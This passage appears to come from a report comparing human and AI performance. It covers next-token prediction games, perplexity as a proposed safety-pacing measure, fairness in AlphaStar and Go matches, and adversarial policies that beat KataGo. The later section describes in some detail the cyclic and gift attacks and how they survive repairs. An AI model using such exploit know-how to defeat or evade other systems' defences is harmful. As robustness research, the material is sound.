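Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this through the scoring. If x turned out to be the true token, the player scored g(x) × log p, and if y did, g(y) × log(1 − p). From the player's point of view, x is the true token and y the model's with a probability proportional to h(x) × g(y). Multiplied by the score, this gives h(x) × g(x) × g(y) × log p. The other case gives h(y) × g(x) × g(y) × log(1 − p). Both contain g(x) × g(y), so the model's habits cancel out, and the best answer is

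p = h(x) / (h(x) + h(y))

This is just the player's opinion of the two tokens. The version people played was rescaled so that an answer of 50% scored zero, and its instructions told players to imagine that the false token was picked at random from the whole vocabulary.

### Which way the estimate is biased

By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than the language models tested. The method can overestimate or underestimate human perplexity by enough to matter for the comparison with the smallest models.

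The sampling makes people look better than they are. In the example with three tokens, a single draw produces A 80% of the time, and the estimate of 1/h(B) is then 2.5 instead of 4, as if the player had given the true token a probability of 40% instead of 25%. The rare draws that would correct this carry the largest weights, and a small sample tends to miss them. The researchers measured the error on models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 draws per passage, it was at most half a bit, even for two very different models. The human data had only about ten draws per passage, so the error may have been larger. GPT-2-small's loss is known exactly, so the bias favours people in the comparison with that model.

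Poor use of probabilities makes people look worse. Suppose GPT-2-small gives the true token a probability of 0.9 and another token 0.01, and a player's opinion is the same, so the player should answer 99%. Nine of the ten draws for that passage repeat the true token, and the website automatically fills in a ratio of 1 for each. The tenth draw is the unlikely token. If the player cautiously answers 90%, the tenth term is (0.9/0.01) × (10/90), or 10, and the average of the ten terms is 1.9. The player's loss is then almost a full bit higher than the model's, whereas an answer of 99% would have added nothing to it. If this happened at every passage, the player's perplexity would be nearly twice the model's, even though the player's opinions matched the model's probabilities.

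Some players also found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that human perplexity was high probably in part because people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often things turn out to be true. The method also assumes that everyone has the same opinion about each passage. This is certainly false, but it is hard to tell whether it makes the result too high or too low.

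Earlier estimates of human perplexity are no more reliable. A 2020 presentation by Steve Omohundro gave a figure of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3, which suggested that people were well ahead. The human figure came from 2017 work by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, who had people rate sentences on a scale from "clearly inhuman" to "clearly human". They fitted a curve relating the ratings to the perplexity of the models of the time, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to where human sentences would lie. Nobody in that study predicted any words, and the human and GPT-3 figures came from different collections of text.

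Claude Shannon had people predict text one letter at a time and estimated from the results that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The tokens in the comparison game average 4.5 characters, so his range corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.5 to 58 per token. On held-out text from the Pile, GPT-Neo-125M has a perplexity of about 29 and GPT-J about 12. Both are within Shannon's range, so we can't tell from his estimate whether people predict text better or worse than either model.

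### What peer review changed

Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asked for further analyses, and the revised paper is more cautious in explaining why people did badly.

One new analysis examined how much the tokens themselves had hindered players. A player may know which word comes next but not how GPT-2 would split it into tokens. The website rejected entries that weren't tokens, but few players had studied the system. The researchers therefore kept only tokens that were complete words, 62% of the total, and the gap between people and models in the guessing game shrank considerably.

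Roger took this to mean that tokenization was a big reason for the poor human scores. The paper treats this as less certain, because the filter also removes many rare names, and models may have done well on those by storing more names than a person remembers. In the comparison game, the correct token was a whole word in 84 of the 120 passages, and analyzing only those passages led to the same conclusion.

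In another analysis, the researchers rounded the answers more coarsely, to 20%, 50% or 80%. This raised the models' perplexity a great deal and the humans' very little. The score therefore depends heavily on how finely a player can express a probability, though people apparently got little benefit from the finer steps they had.

Roger later called the original results "slightly overstated" and added, "I no longer think GPT-2-small is not clearly worse than humans". He probably meant that he no longer thought it clearly better, though the double negative literally means that he had come to think it was, or might be, clearly worse. The first reading would fit his remark about overstatement. He went on to say that people still lose heavily to the smallest models in practical use, such as one with 1.6 billion parameters.

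The revised paper doesn't fully settle the question. Its abstract claims a consistent advantage only for larger models, such as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. Its discussion still suggests that people are worse than models the size of GPT-2-small, but adds that some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice. A fair reading is that untrained people are clearly worse than GPT-3 at this task, but that the comparison with the smallest models is uncertain because it depends on the interface and on how people express probabilities.

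### Nobody trains for this

Shlegeris and colleagues describe even small language models as superhuman at next-token prediction. Some early readers objected that "superhuman" means something different when applied to AlphaGo. Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat, had played Go since childhood and had outperformed a very large number of other players. The people in the guessing game had at most a few hours' experience, and nobody had selected them for talent.

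If "superhuman" means better than the best people, the objection to the word is right. A test with 60 volunteers can't show that a model is superhuman in this sense, because nobody knows who the best people at predicting tokens are. The researchers predict in reply that even the best human players would very probably lose to models substantially larger than GPT-Neo-1.3B.

That prediction is plausible. A typical player would have to improve from 29% to 56% to match GPT-3, and much of the gap is knowledge of names, places and set phrases, which better technique wouldn't supply. But people often keep improving at a new game for years, and five hours is a very short time to look for improvement. A tournament with worthwhile prizes would be a better test. The organisers could invite people with relevant skills, such as editors and crossword champions, give them several months to practise, and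 have them predict whole words so that tokenization didn't matter. They could then plot each player's accuracy over time to see whether it had levelled off.

### Predicting text and writing it

Another objection is that the game measures prediction, while people use language models mainly to produce text. It therefore seems misleading to call a model superhuman at language if it predicts well but writes badly. If engineers trained a robot to play tennis by having it imitate professionals, they would say it had reached human level when it played as well as a person, not merely when it could predict a professional's next muscle movement better than a person could.

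Shlegeris and colleagues were interested in prediction itself because they work on *interpretability*, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model, and the models they study were trained to predict. One hope in that field is that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder again once they pass it. If even small models already predict text better than people do, researchers should expect those models to contain information about text that the researchers themselves don't have.

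A predictor with a lower loss on every token also has a lower loss on the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the text's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. This is a reason to doubt another suggestion from critics, that people might win if the test used whole texts instead of single tokens because coherence over several pages matters more there.

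People have an advantage if the test is to *produce* text like that found on the internet, since what a person writes is by definition something a person would write. The drawback of this test is that a model could at best match people.

A model can be excellent at prediction and poor at writing. Suppose a model's probabilities are perfect except that, at every token, it gives 1% of the probability to continuations no person would write. Its perplexity on human text will be only about 1% higher than without this fault. But if it writes 500 tokens by drawing each one according to its probabilities, it will make at least one such mistake 99% of the time, and a single absurd word can spoil a paragraph. People tend to have the opposite problem. A competent writer needs to find only one good way to continue, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, while a good predictor needs sensible probabilities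 for all the ways other writers might have chosen.

People could therefore still be much better writers than the models that beat them at the guessing game. Researchers can compare writing by asking judges to tell human texts from generated ones, or to pick the better of two texts. Current models would do far better on such a test than GPT-2 or GPT-3, but their scores in a prediction game would not be the reason to expect this.

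### What reading times add

Much of the doubt about the two games concerns the interface, so evidence from people who weren't playing a game is useful. Readers spend less time on words they find predictable. Psychologists can measure reading times by tracking eye movements with a camera or by having people press a key to reveal each word. They can then compare these times with the probabilities a model gave to the same words.

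In their 2026 opinion article *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen write that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. From about 2022, with larger models and much more training data, this relationship reversed, because many words were far more predictable to the models than to readers. They use "superhuman" to mean better than average readers, rather than better than the best.

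They attribute it to memory. Whether "Tupelo" is predictable after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" depends on whether the reader knows the fact and can recall it. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise a passage after seeing it only a few times. In one analysis, names were among the words that were much more predictable to models than to readers, and the gap was wider for larger models.

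Models also have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the text. When a passage appears a second time, they give its words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words much less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

This supports the view that people are bad at next-token prediction for identifiable reasons, and not only because the interface was awkward. The evidence is indirect, though, because reading time also depends on how hard a sentence is to understand. Readers stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but the models' probabilities predict only mild difficulty. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as observational and preliminary. They propose experiments in which they would ask readers which facts they already know and vary how far back in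 a text they must remember.

### A human score on the perplexity scale

Perplexity became part of a policy debate in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use it to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards. Under his plan, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

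Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Such a limit seems to require a human score on whatever scale the developers use. If that scale is perplexity, the score would be hard to obtain and even harder to interpret.

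People would first have to take the same test. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures the logarithm of perplexity on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, but no human score is listed. Only OpenAI's staff could take this test, and some of them wrote the code. The results of the two games with web pages can't supply the missing human score, because perplexity depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that these differences make it hard to compare even different companies' models.

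The measurement would also have to be far more precise than any so far. GPT-3.5 and the recent model differ by only 0.23, which is a third of a bit if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Sampling error alone could reach half a bit in the comparison game.

Even a precise human score would be of little help in judging how capable a model is compared with people. Untrained people do worse than GPT-3 at predicting web text, so a limit at the human level would probably have ruled out models from 2020 that were far behind people at almost everything else. If developers instead let models beat the human score by a set margin, they would need some reason to think that this margin corresponds to a given advantage in ability. Pachocki argues for perplexity on the grounds that new abilities have appeared as it fell in successive models. People don't fit that pattern, since they predict poorly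 but have abilities that models with much lower perplexity lacked.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but notes that perplexity has a related weakness. It reflects only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149.

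Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ widely in what they can do, so a model that matched a human score might be much more or much less capable than a person. Kaplan also wants developers to track ability after all training is complete. Human scores on such a measure would be easier to interpret, because many people spend years practising mathematics or programming, so models could be compared with experts.

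## Whether model and human played on equal terms

In the token-guessing game, people may have done badly partly because they had to guess in units made for a language model. Most matches between people and programs raise similar doubts. If one side saw more, moved faster or had practised for longer, that advantage may explain the result better than a difference in skill.

### Seven kinds of fairness

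Canaan and colleagues sort these advantages into seven kinds. Here is an example of each:

| Kind of fairness | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Perception | OpenAI Five received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on each unit to see them |
| Movement | OpenAI Five named an ability and its target directly, while a person must combine key presses with imprecise mouse movements |
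| Experience | The versions of AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, that beat one professional had each played for hundreds of years in training |
| Knowledge | Deep Blue could look up opening moves and endgame positions during play, which most competitions forbid people to do |
| Computing power | AlphaGo tried out continuations before choosing a move, while a person may not use a spare board |
| Psychology | Kasparov could become tired or afraid, and Deep Blue could not |
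| Common sense | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire on a screen can guess which to collect, attack and avoid, while a program usually has to learn this |

Some of these differences matter only in certain games. AlphaGo had a human assistant who entered each position and placed its stones on the board, but a camera and a robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player. In video games, however, most arguments about fairness concern perception and movement.

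Organisers can narrow the differences in perception and reaction time between programs and people, but not remove them. A program that plays from the same screen image as a person will still judge more accurately whether an enemy is within range. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed it interrupting spells in a way that looked impossible for people. A person can press a key about that quickly when waiting for a single signal, but reacting in the middle of a fight takes longer because the player must notice the spell, choose a response and move the mouse to the right spot.

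Organisers can more easily equalise the information each side has about its opponent. Kasparov complained that he hadn't seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had prepared the program for openings they expected him to play. None of that preparation came up in the 1997 match, but the organisers could have resolved his complaint by giving him the games.

Experience is much harder to equalise. A professional who has played ten hours a day for ten years has about four years of playing time, while AlphaStar had hundreds of years. No human could play that much, and a program trained on only four years of games would be a different and presumably much weaker one.

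Computing power has no common unit for people and programs. Nobody can say how much of a person's energy goes into choosing moves rather than keeping the body alive, and counting the positions each side examines tends to favour the computer heavily. Organisers can still limit a program's hardware or thinking time, which makes the terms clear but not equal.

Rest days reduce human players' fatigue, but the only way to simulate the effect of nerves in a program is to add mistakes to its play in tense positions. That would defeat the purpose of building the strongest possible player. People usually have an advantage in common sense, but it matters little in an abstract game such as Go.

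Complete equality is out of reach, so organisers have to decide which differences matter. When Peter Stone and colleagues, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, considered football matches between people and robots, they wanted to preserve the essence of the game. Their robots should therefore not run much faster than people, and should communicate only through sounds that people could hear. If robots won on those terms, most spectators would agree that they had won at football. This test is harder to apply to StarCraft II, because fast and precise control of an army is part of what makes human professionals good at it.

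### AlphaStar's eleven games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Google DeepMind trained AlphaStar first on records of human games and then by playing it against versions of itself. In December 2018, AlphaStar won five games against TLO, a professional, and five against MaNa, a higher-ranked professional. DeepMind announced these results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game the same day.

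The 10–1 score combines games played on different terms. As Korzekwa explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), TLO played as Protoss, one of the game's three races but not the one he usually played. DeepMind also used 11 different versions of the program, so a weakness a player found in one game might be missing from the next. In the first ten games, AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for anything the game also hides from human players. A person sees about one screenful at a time and has to use actions to move the view.

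The longest argument was about speed. StarCraft players measure it in *actions per minute*, which counts every command, however trivial. In the second game against MaNa, the figures were:

| | MaNa | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the game | 270 | 180 |
| Highest rate over five seconds | 615 | 495 |

AlphaStar was the slower player on these figures, which seems to support DeepMind's claim that it had held the program to human speeds. Korzekwa also looked at what each player was doing when it was fastest. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar was fastest during the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions then were precisely timed combat orders.

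An average is a poor limit on speed because a program can act slowly for a while and then in a fast burst. With a limit that averages 180 actions per minute, a program that acts at a rate of 120 for half a minute can act at a rate of 540 for the next five seconds. A useful limit has to apply to short periods and count only actions that have an effect.

Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's peaks in actions per minute, roughly ten from each of its five December games against MaNa, with peaks from 15 games between human professionals. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 outside combat, sometimes by holding down a key to repeat an order. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350, and he was not confident that any had exceeded 450 with useful combat orders alone. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in combat in every game it won against MaNa, and six times it averaged over 500 for more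 than five seconds.

Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar was fast enough for its speed to have substantially influenced the match. He had to judge which actions belonged to combat, which he warns was often difficult. But AlphaStar's advantage was probably even larger than the rates suggest, because it sent orders straight to the game and could not misclick.

### What changed in the live game and on the ladder

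For the live game, DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar that could see only about one screenful at a time and had to use actions to look elsewhere. MaNa won by exploiting an obvious failure in the way it managed its units. AlphaStar may have lost because it could no longer see the whole map, but the new version had also trained for only half as long. By then MaNa had played five games against AlphaStar, and he may have found a weakness that the earlier version also had.

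Korzekwa suspects that the restricted view and the shorter training were the main causes, but one game isn't enough to tell their effects apart. DeepMind could have tested this by giving both versions equal training and having each play many games against several professionals who had not played AlphaStar before.

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced a broader test in which AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder against people who had agreed to take part. Most of them would not know when they were facing a program. DeepMind restricted the program's view and limited its actions more strictly than in the earlier matches. That October DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the ladder's highest league, with all three races.

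This result is better evidence of AlphaStar's skill than the 10–1 score, because the program played many more people under tighter limits. It does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best human players, since most Grandmasters are not world champions. Anonymity made it harder for opponents to prepare for the program, though some players tried to identify it and posted recordings of games they thought they had played against it.

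### Speed as part of the ability

Some people reject the complaint about speed. Canaan and colleagues cite a commentator named Huang, who argued that because DeepMind was developing methods for complex real-world problems, it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that made full use of its advantages. They add that acting very often and processing more information than a person could may be extremely desirable outside games. Human professionals also practise for years to become faster, and few people would discount their wins for it.

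AlphaStar's wins over MaNa show that it could beat him at StarCraft II, but not that it planned better. Speed alone wasn't enough to win, because simple programs had for years controlled dozens of units individually in battle, which no person can do, and still lost to highly skilled players. AlphaStar must have done other things well too, but its planning could still have been worse than MaNa's, with speed making up the difference.

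A strict speed limit would help to show whether a program wins through better control in battle. In one of the games Korzekwa examined, a professional won with a combat peak of only 215 actions per minute, as far as he could find, so a program held to that rate would still be fast enough to win at professional level. If it kept beating professionals, better control would be a much less likely explanation.

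### Handicaps as a measuring tool

Organisers can also make the terms unequal on purpose to find out how large an advantage the weaker side needs. The handicap at which each side wins half the games measures the gap between them.

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Suppose a professional wins 20% of games against a program with two stones, 45% with three and 70% with four. The handicap that would give each side an even chance is then about 3.2 stones. Games without a handicap would be a much poorer measure of the gap, because the professional might lose all of them whether it was three stones or six.

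Time can serve as a handicap too. Lee Sedol, who retired after his match with AlphaGo, said in March 2026 that he had lost to a program even with a two-stone handicap. Kim reports in *Can't stop AI in Go* that he later "barely" won when the program had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. Lee also said that he had never played AI without a handicap since retiring, so he presumably still had extra stones in the game he won, which makes it hard to tell how much each handicap helped.

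The same number of stones is worth more to some players than to others. Two stones give Black a lead of about 18 points, and software may put Black's chance of winning at 99%, which presumably assumes excellent play from both sides. But the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in an interview in *go lives*, that the program FineArt often gives professionals two stones in casual online games and wins about 90% of them. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a rating lead of about 380 points, so if Morse's figure is right, two stones are still far too few to make those games even.

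### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a leading Go program. Shin received a two-stone handicap. White normally receives about 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, but KataGo, playing White, received only half a point.

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo is also free to download, so professionals can practise against it as much as they like.

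Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 points two days later. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that he received 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a car. Before the match, many in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for him.

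Morse's account shows how much a handicap match can depend on the program's settings. KataGo has a handicap mode, in which it chooses difficult moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Its developers trained this mode by having a version of KataGo that could examine many continuations play against one that could examine far fewer. Morse believes the organisers had at least partly switched the mode off. He thinks that with the mode fully on, KataGo would have made the second game harder for Shin and might have won it.

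Shin also seems to have been unsure of the settings. As Morse understands it, KataGo's opening move in the first game was so unusual that Shin thought the program was playing to exploit him. He played too defensively at first and then, to make up for it, too aggressively. Even if the settings were fair, his uncertainty about them may have led to his loss.

In the second game Shin played a long, complicated opening sequence he had memorised, which filled a corner of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse also thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that the program's main strength was judging which positions were good. If so, an even stricter limit on its thinking time might not have removed that advantage.

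### What the headlines left out

Several reports left the handicap out of their headlines, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. 서울신문 called Shin the first human to break through KataGo's wall in its headline, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), and mentioned the two-stone handicap only in the summary. 강 (2026) announced a comeback win over KataGo in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* and mentioned the handicap in a photo caption.

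Headlines had room to mention the handicap. 천 (2026) included the two stones in the headline, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and described Shin more carefully as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap. The word "official" matters because people had already beaten KataGo with exploits. The headline in 观察者网 begins with the two stones, and the article adds that the match was not on equal terms.

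Leaving out the handicap can make a program seem stronger or weaker than it is. After the first game, 이's headline called AI a wall that even Shin could not get over. A reader who didn't know that Shin had started with two stones would underestimate how far ahead the program was.

### What three games can show

Two wins in three games are very weak evidence of how often Shin would win on these terms. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for his true win rate runs from about 9% to 99%. The handicap that would give him a roughly even chance might be one stone, two or three.

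The result makes it less likely that Shin's chances were as poor as those of the professionals who play FineArt. A player with a 10% chance per game would win at least two out of three only about once in 36 matches. But Shin is stronger than most of those professionals. He also had five hours instead of FineArt's usual minute per move, and KataGo was probably not using its full handicap mode. Any of these could explain why he did better.

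The winning margins seem more informative. Shin began each game about 18 points ahead, so KataGo gained at least 18 points in the first game, about 14 in the second and about 7 in the third. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* uses similar figures to argue that the gap between human and model depends on style and shrinks when the human avoids fighting. It concedes that the figures are rough and that three games are too few to test the idea.

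The third game doesn't show that a head start of only seven points would be enough for Shin. A player who is well ahead can give up points to simplify the position, and Morse thinks Shin did this deliberately. With a smaller lead, Shin would have had to take more risks, and KataGo might have gained much more. Morse notes that, going by the margin, Shin could have kept the game close with Black and no compensation for White, but adds that he doesn't really believe it.

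The sponsors plan to hold a match every year. Morse has heard that next time they may let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turn and use its handicap mode, while keeping the two stones. That would be a stronger test of the human player, but if the result changed, nobody could tell which setting was responsible. To measure the gap in strength, the organisers would need to fix the settings, vary only the handicap, and run about 100 games at each handicap to estimate the win rate to within ten percentage points. No champion will play that many five-hour games, but a group of professionals could each play a few at a faster pace.

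### Which claims need equal terms

Researchers can claim that a program wins under particular conditions without testing it on equal terms with humans, as long as they state those conditions. Someone deciding whether to use a machine for a job should even prefer unequal terms, because the machine will have its full speed and all its sensors on the job. Slowing it to a human pace would make the test less informative.

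Claims about a particular ability require stricter test conditions. To show that a program is the better strategist at StarCraft II, researchers have to limit its speed and its view of the map, since either could win games without better strategy. To show that it learns faster than people, they have to compare the two after the same amount of practice. They don't need to remove differences that don't affect the claim, such as whether a machine or an assistant places the stones in Go.

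Unequal terms also do not undermine a win by the disadvantaged side. KataGo won the first game despite giving Shin two stones and far more time, which is stronger evidence that it is the better player than a win in an even game would have been. Shin's two wins show that he could beat KataGo with those advantages, but he would have to win without the stones to show that the best human player has caught up with the best programs.

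## Whether people can learn to beat the model

Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in 2026, but a few years earlier a weaker player, Kellin Pelrine, had beaten a version of the same program after giving it nine. Pelrine had learned an *exploit*, a way of playing that reliably beats one program but would fail against good human players. A model can therefore have an excellent record against people and still lose almost every game to someone who knows its weakness.

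### Average strength and exploitability

Imagine a rock-paper-scissors club in which 80% of the members always choose scissors, 15% always choose rock and 5% always choose paper. Three possible strategies would have these win rates:

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average in the club | Against someone who knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 0% | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
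| Always paper | 100% | 50% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rock is the best choice in this club, so the rock player would rank near the top of a ladder. The paper player would rank near the bottom but would beat the rock player every time.

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent would score against it than if both sides played perfectly. In a fair game, perfect play gives each side 50%, so the rock player's exploitability is 50 percentage points and the random player's is zero. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can work out the best possible opponent for a Go program, and researchers can only look for one that beats it. If they find one, the program's exploitability is at least that opponent's win rate minus 50%. A failed search doesn't show that the program is unexploitable, because a more thorough search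 might still find a winning opponent.

Programs such as KataGo learn by playing against themselves. This should remove weaknesses, because training adjusts a program's play when it finds ways to beat itself. In idealised versions of self-play, this provably leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit. But a real program learns only from the positions its own games produce, so it may still have weaknesses in other positions.

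### How researchers beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine co-authors trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started by playing randomly and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, first an early, weak version and then stronger ones. To plan its moves, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

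The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% of the computing that went into training KataGo. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, a few stray enemy stones could keep a large territory from counting. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% just before it lost.

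This attack could be seen as a trick with the scoring rules, and the researchers blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But repeating the training against the corrected program produced a new attacker with a much more serious exploit.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo detects the danger to the ring too late, often only one move before it loses the whole group and with it the game.

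This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits* per move. Visits measure how much the program searches before moving, and the researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any person at 4,096. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of more than 600 points over KataGo. Yet amateurs, including novices on a public Go server, beat the attacker easily. Professionals lose to KataGo and would beat those amateurs, so the results form a cycle that includes one of the world's best players. Under Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model, such cycles should be rare at that level of skill.

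### Pelrine's games

Pelrine, a co-author of the paper and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. The 95% interval for his win rate is about 68% to nearly 100%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

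Pelrine also won when he gave the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine stones, a professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or machine. Judged by these handicaps, Pelrine would be at least nine stones stronger than a program that the world's best player could beat only with a head start. Handicaps are therefore a poor measure of the gap in strength when one side has an exploit.

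Other people have since used the attack against KataGo and four other leading programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, said that such programs all judge whether a group is safe in the same faulty way. Another player objected that nobody had looked inside the networks to check. The researchers who found the attack compared KataGo's internal responses to a ring and to a nearly identical position with one stone changed. They found large differences in a few parts of a single layer, and training against the attack changed the same parts. This is good evidence about where the fault lies in KataGo, though it doesn't show exactly what the network calculates.

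### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games even when the program searched 4,096 visits per move.

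Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own method, which its developers had extended as players found new versions of the ring. The second was a contest of nine rounds, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network could. New attackers beat all three:

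| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
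| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every repair to KataGo left a weakness that a new attacker could find, often with much less computing than KataGo's own training had taken. After the nine rounds, the separate attacker needed less than 5% as much. That attacker's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits suggests that the repair made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more, but the last attacker in the series could still beat it at far higher settings. Because the attackers had different amounts of training, the rows do not show whether KataGo became easier or harder to beat over time.

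Nearly all these attacks used some form of ring. To a person the forms look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not transfer what they learned from one form to the next. The researchers also found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

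People could still carry out several of the attacks on the repaired programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games, includes Pelrine's March 2024 win over the December 2023 version of KataGo, though the program was playing without search. The collection describes the gift attack as hard for people to learn, because it requires more precision when the program searches more.

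The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. They have not tested this directly.

In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reported that a network that combines transformer layers with the more usual kind defends better against the cyclic attacker. This is encouraging, but KataGo had also learned to beat the original attacker, and it then lost to a retrained one. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks among the known imperfections of leading programs. The KataGo project released another strong model in March 2026. It is an open question whether a newly trained attacker,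 or a person who had studied one, could beat that model.

### OpenAI Five's four days in public

A machine found the cyclic attack, and people learned it afterwards. In April 2019, OpenAI's public trial of its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, tested whether people could find an exploit by themselves. OpenAI knew that its earlier one-on-one program was exploitable and wanted to learn how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Before the trial, the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) predicted that somebody would find a simple trick that worked. He also expected every professional team to try, because a team that won consistently would get free publicity and a team that lost could keep quiet.

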